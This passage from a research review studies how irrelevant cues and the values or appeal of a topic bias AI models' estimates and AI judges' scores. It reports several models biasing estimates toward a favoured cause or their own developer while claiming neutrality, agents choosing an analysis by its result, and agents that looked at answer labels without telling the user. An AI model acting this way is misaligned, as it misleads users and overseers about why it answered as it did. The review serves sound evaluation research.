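The 2.66% allowance may be too small. The salaries in the records are prevailing wages, the going rates for an occupation in a given area at a given level of skill and responsibility. Trabelsi and colleagues matched the jobs on this level but did not show it to the models. If AI titles tend to go with higher-level jobs, a model given only the title should add more than 2.66%, because the title is also evidence about the level. Employers can also pay above the going rate, and they may do so more often for AI specialists. In either case the real excess would be smaller than 7.32%. Too few pairs of titles differed only by the word "AI", so Trabelsi and colleagues had to swap whole titles, and other words in them may have contributed to the excess.

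In the last task, the models estimated how many degrees and other credentials a university programme awarded in one year. They overestimated more for AI programmes than for similar programmes in 15 neighbouring computing fields. The difference was 28.47%, with a 95% interval from 12.8% to 46.3%. It was at least as large when AI was compared with computer science alone, so a general enthusiasm for high technology is an unlikely explanation.

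When the models had the programme's figure for the previous year, the difference was only 14.57% and barely significant. Models with less information should rely more on an overall impression of AI, but also more on a belief that AI programmes are growing fast, which could be exaggerated without any liking for AI. Trabelsi and colleagues did not measure how favourably each model viewed AI, so they can't tell these explanations apart.

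### The price of a necklace

A cue can also be evidence in ways that are hard to quantify. Lee (2026), in *Does the Outfit Change the Price?*, photographed a necklace that had cost $2.43. In one picture a woman wore it with a tailored blazer in front of a wood-panelled wall, and in another it lay flat with nobody in view. Four models priced it at 1.9 to 3.3 times as much in the formal picture as in the flat one. Six models also priced it from written descriptions of the scene, and all six gave higher prices for the formal setting than for a recycling yard.

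Lee calls this a halo effect, but people in formal dress do tend to wear more expensive jewellery. You can't tell from a photograph what a gold-coloured chain is made of, so the clothes are some evidence of its price, though nobody knows how much they should add to the estimate.

Telling the models to disregard the clothing and the setting removes that excuse. Claude Fable 5 still priced the necklace 2.6 times as high in the formal picture as in the recycling yard, down from 3.3 times without the instruction. The other models showed no detectable change. The test used one necklace and one wearer, with about ten conversations per model and picture, so it can't show how large the effect is for jewellery in general.

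### The same health records, labelled vaccine or alcohol

A model makes few choices when it produces a single estimate. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, Yang (2026) instead had AI agents carry out whole data analyses. AI agents are language models that can act on a computer, for example by writing and running code. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model GLM-5.2.

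In the medical task, each agent received 20,000 made-up health records and had to decide whether an exposure causes cancer of the pharynx, part of the throat. Yang called the exposure COVID-19 vaccination, "exposure X" or alcohol use, and kept all the numbers the same. Other tasks covered election fraud and the likely outcome of a war. The main experiment used ten versions of the data for each task, three labels and four agents, and ran each combination five times, for a total of 1,800 runs.

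The exposure in the medical data was harmful. An agent that adjusted for patients' characteristics before the exposure would find an odds ratio of 1.8 to 1.9, meaning the exposure nearly doubled the odds of cancer. But the records also listed doctor's visits and medicines from after the exposure. Adjusting for these is a mistake when estimating the exposure's total effect, because the exposure may have caused them. In these data, the mistake makes the harm look smaller and can hide it completely.

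Yang also made a second set of records in which the exposure was harmless. With these records, the same mistake leads the model to find a harm that doesn't exist. The table gives the results for both sets. The "gap" is the percentage of alcohol runs in which the model found a harm minus the same percentage for vaccine runs.

| Agent | Gap, harmful exposure | Gap, harmless exposure | Made the mistake, harmful exposure (alcohol / vaccine) | Made the mistake, harmless exposure (alcohol / vaccine) |
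|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84 points | 24 points | 6% / 66% | 0% / 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 70 points | 44 points | 0% / 8% | 12% / 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 88 points | 56 points | 40% / 72% | 20% / 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 6 points | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

Three of the four agents reached very different conclusions from identical numbers. Much of this difference could still be sound reasoning. Alcohol is a known cause of this cancer and vaccination is not, and the prompt asked for the agent's "best causal interpretation", which invites it to use what it already knows. Bayes' rule gives the effect of such knowledge:

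$$\text{odds after the data} = \text{odds before the data} \times \text{strength of the data}$$

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the records are 20 times as likely if the exposure is harmful as if it is harmless. An agent that was already 95% sure that alcohol causes this cancer would end up more than 99% sure. If it had given the vaccine a 1% chance of causing the cancer, it would raise that to about 17%. It would then answer "yes" for alcohol and "no" for the vaccine, and neither answer would be a mistake. In the harmless data, an agent that blames alcohol is wrong about what the records show, even though alcohol does cause this cancer in reality.

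Yang's labels can't isolate valence, because alcohol both seems worse than vaccination and is much more likely to cause throat cancer. Before the experiment, Yang asked the agents which of two claims was more likely, with 162 comparisons for each task. All four agents considered alcohol the most likely cause of the cancer and vaccination the least likely. Yang did not measure how good or bad each exposure seemed to them. A fairer test of valence would need an exposure that seems bad but is no more likely to cause throat cancer than vaccination is.

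Results from the war task hint that belief matters more than liking. Agents tended to give Turkey a better chance of decisive success against Cyprus than they gave China against Taiwan, although the evidence was the same. This ranking matches their earlier beliefs, and it is hard to think of a like or dislike that would produce it.

#### Choosing an analysis by its result

Prior knowledge is a poor justification for how some of the agents analysed the data. An odds ratio is calculated from the records by a particular method, so a strong belief about vaccines is no reason to report a different one. An agent might have a reason to adjust for later doctor's visits in a study of vaccines, such as a suspicion that vaccinated people see doctors more often and so receive more diagnoses. But then it should make the same adjustment whatever the result.

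Under the vaccine label, Claude Opus 4.8 settled on the mistaken adjustment in 66% of runs when this made the vaccine look safer, and in none when it would have made the vaccine look harmful. For GLM-5.2, the figures were 72% and none. After first running the correct analysis on the data that showed harm, Claude also ran about four times as many further commands when the label was vaccine as when it was alcohol. Yang considers this suggestive evidence of motivated reasoning.

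Gemini's results look different. Its gap in the harmful data was 70 points, so it answered "no" to harm in at least 70% of the vaccine runs, but it chose the mistaken adjustment in only 8% of those runs. Most of its "no" answers must have had another cause, which could be a tendency to reject surprising results.

Yang then gave GLM-5.2 less freedom in the medical task. In the original version, 12% of its vaccine runs found the harm. That rose to 28% when the prompt specified that the question was about the exposure's total effect, and to 46% when the materials also made clear that the visits and medicines came after the exposure. All its alcohol runs found the harm in all three versions, so the gap fell from 88 to 72 and then 54 points. The gap between the average odds ratios fell more steeply, from about 0.41 to 0.33 and then 0.15. With clear guidance, the agent reported fairly similar odds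 ratios under both labels but still drew different conclusions, as someone with strong prior beliefs would.

GPT-5.6 Sol had the same beliefs about vaccines and alcohol as the other models, but it often used the same analysis rule regardless of the result. In the election task, it still reported more manipulation when the label was Venezuela than when it was the United States.

### Changing what happens if the estimate is high

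In Yang's tasks, the agent had no stake in the answer. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) added one in *Value Leakage*. They asked models for the most accurate possible estimates of quantities such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes. The user then mentioned a bet with a friend, under which a donation would go to a good cause if the estimate was above a threshold and to a bad one otherwise. In half of the prompts, the causes were swapped. The threshold was the model's own median estimate without the bet, so the estimates of a model unaffected by the bet would send the donation to the good cause half the time.

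Betley and colleagues scored the bias as

$$\text{bias} = 2\,(p - 0.5)$$

where p is the share of estimates on the good side. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 0.8, which means that roughly 90% of their estimates favoured the good cause. GPT-5.6 scored 0.16, or 58%. The bias persisted when UNICEF replaced the unnamed good cause. It was among the largest when the only consequence was that the user and the friend might have to run 200 metres naked.

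Value leakage is different from valence leakage. By a model's values, Betley and colleagues mean its preferences that follow some general principle, such as wanting good causes to receive money. Valence is how good or bad the thing being judged seems to the model. When money depends on the number of spots on a giraffe, the model has a reason to prefer one answer, but the spots seem no better or worse. A model could misjudge nuclear power's emissions because it dislikes nuclear power, without caring what anyone does with the answer.

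In another test, a user thinking of investing in an AI company asked for the chance that the "AI bubble" would burst within five years. Claude models gave a lower chance when the company was Anthropic, which makes Claude, than when it was a competitor. OpenAI's GPT models showed no such preference, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly less favourable when the user named Google, its developer.

A model might reasonably have taken the question to be about the company's own prospects, and some models did discuss them. A second version makes that reading less likely. The user quoted a tweet that argued language models won't lead to artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) and ended by tagging a company. The user then asked how likely it was that any company would get there with language models. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 still gave a more favourable forecast when the tweet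 tagged Anthropic, although a tag is no evidence about what any company will achieve.

The GPT models may score low because they have weaker preferences for good causes or for OpenAI, rather than because they are better at keeping questions separate. Betley and colleagues also developed most of the tests on Claude models, which probably makes Claude look worse in comparison.

#### Labelled answers and requests for fairness

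In a third test, two coding agents, Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.7) and OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.4), picked the best of four answers to each question. One model had written all the answers, but the file attributed them at random to two Anthropic and two OpenAI models. An unbiased grader would pick the answer attributed to each model 25% of the time.

Both agents more often chose answers labeled with the name of a stronger model. This might be partly legitimate, since a strong author is weak evidence of a good answer when the answer is hard to judge. But each agent also favored its own developer. On mathematical proofs, Claude Code chose answers labeled Claude Opus 3, an old Anthropic model, 37% of the time and answers labeled GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, 26% of the time. Codex preferred answers labeled GPT-4o on everyday instructions but not on the proofs. When Betley and colleagues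 asked the models to rate the abilities of Claude Opus 3 and GPT-4o directly, the ratings did not explain these choices.

Telling the agents to load only the columns suitable for a fair and objective assessment made Claude Code unbiased, but not Codex. Both were unbiased when told to load only the question and answer columns. This worked by keeping the agents from seeing the labels, so it doesn't show that either can read a label and ignore it. Lee's instruction, which left the clothes visible, was much less effective.

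### Do models disclose the influence?

A user could correct for a bias if the model's output disclosed it. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Betley and colleagues checked whether this text would alert a reader to the bias. For most commercial models, they could see only summaries of the reasoning.

In one run of the giraffe question, the good cause would benefit if Claude Opus 4.6 answered below 40 million. Its first estimate was 54 million. It revised its assumptions several times, moving through 48 and 41 million to a final answer of 36 million. It repeatedly wrote that it was ignoring the bet and giving its honest estimate. Qwen3.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, by contrast, often wrote openly that they were aiming for the side of the threshold that would help the good cause.

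We can't tell whether the bet changed any single answer. Betley and colleagues therefore estimated what share of each model's answers must have been biased, and assumed that these were the ones with the most candid reasoning. Even under this generous assumption, a large share of the Claude models' biased answers came with a denial. For this question, they could also check the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8, which was even less candid than the summaries.

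How much a model discloses also depends on the question. When asked about the AI bubble, Claude models often mentioned a conflict of interest but did not say whether it had affected their estimates. When a user with a job offer from Anthropic asked only for relevant research papers, Claude Fable 5 did the same in 58% of its reasoning. It cited a paper that favours accepting the offer 50% of the time, compared with 15% when the user already worked at Anthropic. In the 500 grading-test runs checked for each agent, neither agent told the user that it had looked at the labels.

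Asking the model afterwards what affected its judgment may not help much. Claude Fable 5 told Lee in all 24 conversations that different clothes would have changed its price estimate, and GPT-5.6 agreed in 43 of 62. But Lee had already told them the true price and that both pictures showed the same necklace. Like the students in Nisbett and Wilson's experiment, a model may give a plausible explanation for its judgment without access to the real cause.

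One of Betley and colleagues' tests shows how a procedure can look neutral when it isn't. They asked GPT-5.5 to choose at random between two leisure activities and gave it a clock that returned the time to the microsecond. The model always consulted the clock, but it still favoured activities it had rated highly in other conversations, with a correlation of 0.53. Often it decided what the digits would mean only after seeing them. With a coin flip, which leaves less to interpret, the correlation fell to 0.14. Yang's agents could also choose a method after they knew its result.

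### Pleasant pictures and risky choices

None of these experiments varied valence alone. *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* (Zheng, 2026) came closer by showing models pictures unrelated to the question. The 691 pictures ranged from violent scenes to marriage proposals, and volunteers rated how positive or negative each one was. Eight OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to versions of GPT-5.4, each played 100 rounds of an investment game with six decisions per round.

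Before every decision, the model looked at a random picture and described what memories it brought to mind. It then chose between a bond that always paid $3 and a stock that either paid or lost $10. In some rounds the stock was good and gained 75% of the time, and in others it was bad and gained 25% of the time. The model had to work out which from the results so far. After k gains in n results, the correct probability that the stock is good is

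$$\frac{1}{1 + 3^{\,n-2k}}$$

For example, the probability is 90% after four gains in six results. The stock has a higher expected payoff than the bond only when this probability is above 80%.

Zheng told the models that the picture had no connection with the investment, but pleasant pictures still made them choose the stock more often. When the pictures were ranked from most negative to most positive and divided into tenths, the chance of choosing the stock rose by 1.68 percentage points with each step up. Zheng multiplies this by ten to get 16.8 points, but there are only nine steps from the lowest tenth to the highest, which gives about 15 points. The models' stated probabilities stayed close to the correct ones and changed by only about 0.03 points per step.

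If this pattern is general, a test based on recommendations would exaggerate how much valence affects factual judgments. A model that advises against a drug after an unpleasant conversation might still give the right figure for its side effects. But the game favoured accurate probabilities. The answer follows from a short calculation, so an impression is unlikely to change it much. The models also gave their probabilities after making the choice and seeing its result, when the picture was no longer recent. When Zheng asked for the probability straight after the picture, a more pleasant picture raised it by a small but statistically significant amount.

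The models' choices departed from their stated probabilities even when Zheng showed no pictures, so the pictures can't fully explain those choices. The pictures affected the GPT-5.4 models less than the older models.

### Leakage, legitimate inference or undecided

None of these experiments measured how favourably each model viewed a contested drug or technology and then asked it about a fact that the evidence had settled. Sorting the findings therefore takes some judgment, mainly about whether the cue counted as evidence.

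| Finding | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Small rise in stated probability straight after a pleasant picture (Zheng) | Leakage | A random picture is no evidence about a stock |
| Claude's more favourable forecast when a tweet tags Anthropic (Betley and colleagues) | Leakage | The question is about any company |
| Claude Code's preference for answers labelled as Anthropic's (Betley and colleagues) | Probably leakage | One model wrote all the answers |
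| First 2.66% of the rise in predicted salary (Trabelsi and colleagues) | Legitimate inference | The AI jobs did pay more |
| Remaining 7.32% of the rise (Trabelsi and colleagues) | Undecided | The title may be evidence of a higher-level job |
| Higher estimates of credentials from AI programmes (Trabelsi and colleagues) | Undecided | An exaggerated belief about growth would have the same effect |
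| Different conclusions about vaccines and alcohol (Yang) | Partly legitimate inference | Alcohol is a known cause of the cancer |
| Higher price for a necklace in a formal setting (Lee) | Undecided | Clothes are some evidence about jewellery |

Two further findings show clear errors that may have nothing to do with valence. The giraffe estimates changed because of the consequences they would have, not because of any opinion of giraffes. Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 chose their analyses partly by the result, which no prior belief can justify, but the cause could have been a belief about vaccines, a liking for them, or both.

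## Whether AI judges score separate criteria separately

Like the raters Thorndike studied, an AI judge often has to score one thing on several criteria. A developer comparing two chatbots might ask a judge to score their answers from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and clarity. The judge receives the question, the answer and a description of each criterion, then writes its scores, sometimes after a few sentences of reasoning. Developers also use such scores as rewards in training. If a judge gives accurate answers low accuracy scores because something else about them seems bad, models trained on those scores will learn to avoid such answers.

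When an AI judge writes all its scores in one reply, a 5 for clarity can make a 5 for accuracy more likely. Developers can prevent this by asking about each criterion in a fresh conversation. But the judge still reads the whole answer each time, so a badly organised answer may make a poor overall impression that lowers every score.

### Residual halo in essay scores

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Alibaba score 2,377 student essays three times each. The newest models were Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, which are no longer current. Of the essays, 977 were practice essays in Portuguese for Brazil's national secondary-school exam, and the models scored these on five competencies. The other 1,400 were in English, and two trained people had already scored each one.

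A judge's scores on the five competencies correlated at 0.48 to 0.79, but good writers tend to do well on all five, so this reveals little about halo. Sunkavalli therefore measured residual halo, the correlation between a rater's scores on different criteria that remains after real differences in quality are removed. This starts with a statistical model that predicts every score:

$$\log\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = \theta_n - \alpha_j - \delta_d - \rho_r - \tau_k$$

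The left side compares the probability that an essay scores at level k with the probability that it scores one level below. On the right, θ is the quality of essay n, α is the severity of judge j and δ is the difficulty of competency d. The last two terms adjust for the repetition and for how hard it is to reach level k. Severity matters because the judges' average totals for the same essays differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000.

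Sunkavalli then subtracted the predicted scores from the actual ones and standardised the remainders. For each judge, the residual halo is the average correlation between these remainders over all pairs of competencies. A positive value means that when the judge scores an essay higher than predicted on one competency, it tends to do so on the others too. The residual halo averaged 0.26 over the 12 judges, ranging from 0.15 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 to 0.49 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite.

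The method can't detect a bias that every judge shares, which matters for contested technologies. It estimates a single number for each essay's quality from all the raters' scores, so a shared impression counts as quality and drops out of the remainders. If all 12 judges disliked essays in favour of nuclear power, their residual halo wouldn't show it. Judges do seem to share many of their errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared judges with human raters on seven sets of texts, and on all seven the judges agreed with one another more than with the humans, though a shared habit of marking strictly could also produce this. Residual halo can also overstate the halo effect, because a single number can't represent a student who is good at two related skills and bad at the rest.

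Sunkavalli had planned to compare the judges with trained people, and the first comparison suggested that the judges had more halo. But the judges had scored Portuguese essays, while the people had scored English ones on different criteria. So Sunkavalli had 11 of the judges score two sets of the English essays on the criteria the people had used, and fitted one statistical model per set to the judges' and people's scores together.

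| Essay set | Residual halo of the judges | Median judge | The two trained raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No judge had more residual halo than the more affected human on either set. Sunkavalli finds no credible evidence that judges have more of it than trained raters, and considers the question open, partly because this check came after the first result was known.

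When Sunkavalli analysed the human scores without the judges' scores, they gave values of only 0.00 to 0.26, so the joint analysis doesn't show that the judges have less halo than people. The two analyses probably differ partly because the scores of 11 judges outweigh those of two people in the joint estimate of how good an essay is. When people like an essay more than the models do, the joint analysis treats their higher scores as halo.

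### One call or several

Sunkavalli also tested separate calls, using six cheaper models and 125 of the Portuguese essays. Median residual halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and it fell for five of the six models. This was a small, exploratory test, and part of the fall may have occurred because one chance choice of words in a single call can affect all five scores. Less halo also does not guarantee more accurate scores, as the research on job performance ratings showed.

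Other work confirms that judging criteria together changes some of a judge's verdicts. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) used medical conversations in which a chatbot's reply either meets or fails each criterion on a checklist. Qwen3-32B, an Alibaba model, gave the same verdict on a criterion 89% of the time whether it judged the criteria together or separately. All the verdicts matched in only 36% of conversations. This figure is lower because each conversation has up to ten criteria, and the verdict on each has an 11% chance of changing.

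The models almost always repeated their verdicts when the prompt stayed the same, so these changes aren't random noise. Just reordering the checklist could change a verdict, which suggests that some of the problem is distraction rather than a halo effect.

The same work trained models to reason about each criterion in a joint call as they would in a separate one. On scientific questions, this raised the agreement between joint and separate scores from 77% to 91% for the smaller Qwen3-8B. It did not help Qwen3-32B on the medical conversations. The training also copies any bias in the separate verdicts. Developers may find it simpler to make the separate calls, which, according to Rao and Callison-Burch, cost far less than their number suggests.

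### CorrGap

Asking an AI judge to score each criterion in a separate call doesn't fully separate the scores. Li and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text*, found that a text's other qualities still affected the scores of judges that considered one criterion at a time.

Their measure, CorrGap, relies on texts that are good in one respect and bad in others. Suppose a judge has to score news summaries for relevance. If a summary is about as relevant as it is fluent and coherent, a judge that follows its overall impression will still get the relevance score right. The impression will mislead it about a summary that covers the important news in terrible prose. A judge with a halo should therefore be less accurate on mismatched texts like this one. Li and Chaturvedi test this in four steps:

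1. They convert the human scores on each criterion to percentiles, because people use the scale differently for different criteria.
2. For each text t, they calculate how far its percentile p on the target criterion i is from its average percentile on the other criteria:

$$\Delta_{i,t} = \left|\, p_{i,t} - \operatorname{mean}_{k \neq i}\; p_{k,t} \,\right|$$

3. They take all the texts with the same human score on the target criterion, say a 3 for relevance, and put the half with the larger differences in a mismatched group and the rest in a matched group. They repeat this for every other score.
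4. In each group, they correlate the judge's scores ŝ with the human scores s, and compare the two correlations:

$$\text{CorrGap}_i = \left|\, \text{corr}_{\text{matched}}(s_i, \hat{s}_i) - \text{corr}_{\text{mismatched}}(s_i, \hat{s}_i) \,\right|$$

The third step is needed because a correlation depends on how widely the true scores vary. If one group contained mostly 1s and 5s and the other mostly 3s, an imperfect judge would show different correlations even without a halo effect. With correlations of 0.50 and 0.30, CorrGap would be 0.20, which Li and Chaturvedi write as 20.

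The researchers checked the CorrGap measure by applying it to FactScore, a method that splits a summary into single claims and checks each against the source. This leaves little room for style to affect the score, and CorrGap was between 5 and 6, not statistically significant. When the same three models judged factual consistency in the ordinary way, CorrGap was between 12 and 22 and significant for all three.

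Li and Chaturvedi then tested ten models on news summaries, summaries of reviews, stories and chat replies. Every model had a significant CorrGap on some criteria, and in all these cases it was less accurate on the mismatched texts, as expected from a halo effect. On news summaries, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini had an average CorrGap of 20, with a significant gap on all four criteria. Bigger models were generally more accurate but did not always have smaller gaps. Scores from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B correlated better with human scores than those from the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B (0.42 against 0.27), but its average CorrGap was slightly larger (18 against 17).

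Human scoring errors are an unlikely explanation for the gap. A mistake on one criterion can make a text mismatched, but human raters agreed with one another about equally often in both groups. Their agreement is weaker evidence against errors caused by an impression they all shared. Mismatched texts may also be harder to judge. Because CorrGap is an absolute value, chance alone makes it positive, and small samples can produce large gaps. For the review summaries, with only 140 texts, some models had an average CorrGap of about 20 but a significant gap on only one of the four criteria.

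### Deleting irrelevant reasons

Li and Chaturvedi also propose a remedy, DimCheck, for judges that write out their reasoning before they score. A language model goes through the reasoning once for each of the other criteria and deletes any evidence that bears on that criterion but not on the one being scored. The judge then gives a new score based on the edited reasoning.

In one example, Qwen3-32B scored how well a story fitted its prompt about a woman in blue. It gave the story 2 out of 5, partly because the story lacked a clear structure and jumped between events. After DimCheck deleted these complaints, the judge gave it a 3, the same as the human score.

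The table compares the average CorrGap of DimCheck with that of three simpler approaches. Lower is better.

| Judge | One criterion at a time | Same, with an instruction to ignore other criteria | All criteria together | DimCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.3 | 18.6 | 18.9 | 16.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 16.1 | 16.3 | 15.2 | 14.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 16.4 | 16.1 | 20.5 | 13.9 |

Telling the judge to ignore other criteria made almost no difference. Lee's instruction to disregard the clothes likewise had little effect on most models' prices for the necklace. Separate scoring was clearly better than joint scoring only for Qwen3-32B, so the halved halo effect that Sunkavalli found may not carry over to other judges and texts. DimCheck reduced CorrGap by 10% to 15% and left the correlation with human scores almost unchanged.

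DimCheck edited between 56% and 84% of each judge's reasoning texts, but only 8% to 10% of the scores changed. Irrelevant remarks are therefore common, but most of them either have no effect on the score or reflect an impression that remains after the remark is removed, because the judge still has the text it is scoring. DimCheck is also slow. Llama 3.3 70B took about 20 minutes to score the news summaries and another 120 to edit its reasoning. Li and Chaturvedi trained a smaller model that did the editing in about 20 minutes on one graphics processor instead of four, with similar results.

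### Are overall scores built from the parts?

AI judges often score individual criteria as well as giving an overall verdict. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) examined four judges on a popular chatbot test. The judges had instructions to compare answers separately on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then give a verdict. Scores on most pairs of criteria had rank correlations above 0.93, so the five sets of scores were nearly interchangeable.

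This resembles an extreme halo, but stronger chatbots may really be better on most of the criteria. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, shows that such statistics can easily reflect the texts instead of the judge. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked short science answers for which Zhu knew the correct marks. The judge made errors, but a standard measure of how consistently checklist items rank the answers was almost the same for its marks (0.522) as for the correct ones (0.523).

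The overall verdicts are also hard to reconcile with a simple halo effect. If one impression determined both the scores and the verdict, the five criterion scores should predict the verdict well. They left 26% of the variation in verdicts unexplained for GPT-4o mini, but about 90% for a DeepSeek model with its reasoning turned off.

Bhat and Varma, in *What makes the whole?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, found much tighter links in summaries, dialogues and essays. The criterion scores accounted for 76% to 93% of the variation in overall scores. A judge could produce this pattern by adding up the criterion scores, or by forming an overall impression first and choosing criterion scores to match. Bhat and Varma also made texts worse in one particular respect, and found that a judge can be insensitive to such changes even when its overall score is easy to reconstruct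 from its criterion scores. The judges' implied ranking of the criteria by importance bore almost no relation to the human ranking. The structure of the scoring instructions explained 17 times as much of the variation in how judges combined the criteria as the choice of model did.

### When a label changes the scores

Experiments that change only a label provide stronger evidence than correlations between scores. The coding agents in Betley and colleagues' label experiment only had to pick the best answer, but Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected scores on several criteria in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*.

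In one experiment, ten models each chose 20 story ingredients from a shared list of 200, so that writing style wouldn't reveal the author. The same models then scored these selections from 1 to 7. Afterwards, each judge saw selections it had scored about equally, labeled as either its own or another language model's. The label was false half the time.

The "own" label raised scores by 0.53 for originality, 0.57 for depth, 0.29 for coherence and 0.32 for whether the story was worth telling. Scores did not detectably depend on who had actually made the selection. The judges had scored the paired selections about equally without labels, so the label gave them no good reason to change their scores.

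A halo effect would explain this result, but it fits less well with a follow-up on research proposals. On a 10-point scale, the "own" label raised scores for novelty by 0.24 and excitement by 0.21 but lowered feasibility by 0.12. A general liking for their own work should have led the judges to raise all three scores. They may instead have associated their own work with bold but impractical ideas, which would be a stereotype rather than valence leakage.

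A label can also change a judgment that has a correct answer. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) asked eight models whether pieces of code contained security flaws, and attributed the same code to either a principal security engineer or a newly hired junior developer. They measured how much the label changed the rates of correct and false alarms, and found an average effect of 18.4%. Most models flagged code more often when it was attributed to the junior developer, although some flagged it more often when it was attributed to the engineer. Flagging the junior developer's code somewhat more often is reasonable if junior developers make more mistakes and the model can't tell whether the code is safe. But a model that has found a flaw shouldn't dismiss it because an expert wrote the code.

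*Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) came closest to testing judgments about contested technologies and policies. Four models rated how far they agreed with 4,800 statements on 24 subjects, including COVID-19 policies, healthcare and the environment. Attributing a statement to "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four. Agreement fell most in the Chinese model DeepSeek Reasoner, by about 6 points overall and 24 points on international politics.

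One of its ratings suggests that dislike need not be the cause. DeepSeek Reasoner rated its agreement with a statement in favour of Taiwan's sovereignty at 85% when the author was described only as "a person", and at 0% when the author was described as a person from China. It reasoned that a Chinese person should support the One-China principle, so it seems to have judged whether the opinion suited the author. Because the ratings measure agreement with an opinion rather than accuracy, even this experiment can't show whether a judge would mark down a true statement about a subject it dislikes.

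### A test with nuclear power or a disputed drug

The other studies mostly used essays, summaries, stories and code. To test contested technologies, an experimenter could ask a judge to score answers for accuracy when the truth is sometimes favourable to the technology and sometimes not. For nuclear power, one question could be about carbon emissions, where the accurate answer is favourable, and another about the construction costs of recent Western plants, where it is unfavourable. The experimenter would write an accurate answer and a wrong one to each, with the same length and tone. These accuracy scores out of 10 are made up:

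| Question | Accurate answer | Wrong answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon emissions | 7.1 (favourable) | 3.9 (unfavourable) | 3.2 |
| Construction costs | 8.6 (unfavourable) | 2.4 (favourable) | 6.2 |

This judge prefers the accurate answer both times, so a simple count of its correct choices would show no problem. Suppose, however, that it takes b points off every favourable answer and adds b points to every unfavourable one. On emissions, this narrows the difference between the accurate and the wrong answer by 2b, and on costs it widens the difference by 2b. If the judge would otherwise separate accurate from wrong answers equally well on both questions, then

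$$b = \frac{6.2 - 3.2}{4} = 0.75$$

The judge might have more knowledge of costs than of emissions, which would also widen the difference on costs. The experimenter should therefore use many questions, check the judge's knowledge by having it answer them itself, and repeat the test with a technology it views neutrally.

A label swap avoids much of this difficulty. The prompt could contain a short report of an invented trial in which a drug cut relapses from 40 to 25 per 100 patients, followed by an answer that summarises the trial correctly. The drug would be called thalidomide in half of the calls and have an invented name in the other half. The judge would score how accurately the answer reflects the report. The answer is equally faithful to the report under either name, whatever else the judge knows about thalidomide.

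The wording of the criterion matters. If the prompt asks only whether the answer is "accurate", a judge could reasonably mark it down for leaving out birth defects. If it asks whether the answer gives the correct number of relapses, the judge only has to compare two figures, and any bias may not show. Asking whether "a large reduction in relapses" is a fair description of the result falls between the two. The experimenter could also compare prompts that ask only about accuracy with prompts that also ask about safety and helpfulness. If the name has a larger effect on the accuracy score in the second kind, the other criteria are influencing that score.

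Finally, the test needs a positive control, such as answers that wrongly give 35 relapses instead of 25. Some judges may well fail it. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), seven judges scored 0.945 for keeping their verdict when an edit did not change the property being judged, but 0.319 for changing their verdict when it did.

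## Whether models represent "good" and "true" in the same way internally

The evidence so far comes from what models write. With an open model, whose internal calculations anyone can read and alter, researchers can also check whether the model uses the same internal signal when it approves of a thing as when it agrees with a claim. If it does, the shared signal would be an obvious explanation for valence leakage.

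A language model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer it represents every piece of the text as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. A direction is a fixed pattern of increases and decreases in these numbers, and a text's position along it measures how strongly its activations show that pattern. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which a collection of activations varies most. In steering, a researcher adds some amount of a direction to the activations while the model runs, to see how its answers change.

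### One axis for opinions, words and the alphabet

In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) presented Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B with 175 opinion statements on 40 topics, such as "Abortion should be a legal option." The model answered A to support a statement or B to oppose it. Lu and colleagues recorded the model's activations just before it answered for 134 of the statements, chosen so that it supported about half, and applied principal component analysis to them.

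At layer 28 of 48, the main component accounted for 26.3% of the variation in the activations. A statement's position along this component had a correlation of 0.89 with the model's choice, much stronger than for any other component.

Lu and colleagues found two more axes in the same way. For the first, the model judged whether 80 words, such as "gain" and "loss", were positive or negative. For the second, it judged whether statements such as "'a' comes before 'b'" were right or wrong. Positions on each new axis correlated closely with positions on the opinion axis, at 0.964 for the words and 0.995 for the statements about the alphabet. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model judges what is good and what is true largely along one dimension, which they call the valence-assent axis.

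These correlations make the axes look more alike than they are. Suppose the activations for the alphabet statements form two tight clusters, one for "right" and one for "wrong". Any two directions that separate the clusters will produce almost perfectly correlated scores, even if the directions are quite different, because each gives high scores to one cluster and low scores to the other. Lu and colleagues also compared the directions themselves, on a scale where identical directions score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0. The opinion axis scored 0.556 with the word axis (an angle of about 56 degrees) and 0.640 with the alphabet axis (about 50 degrees).

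The table gives both measures for the eight models they tested.

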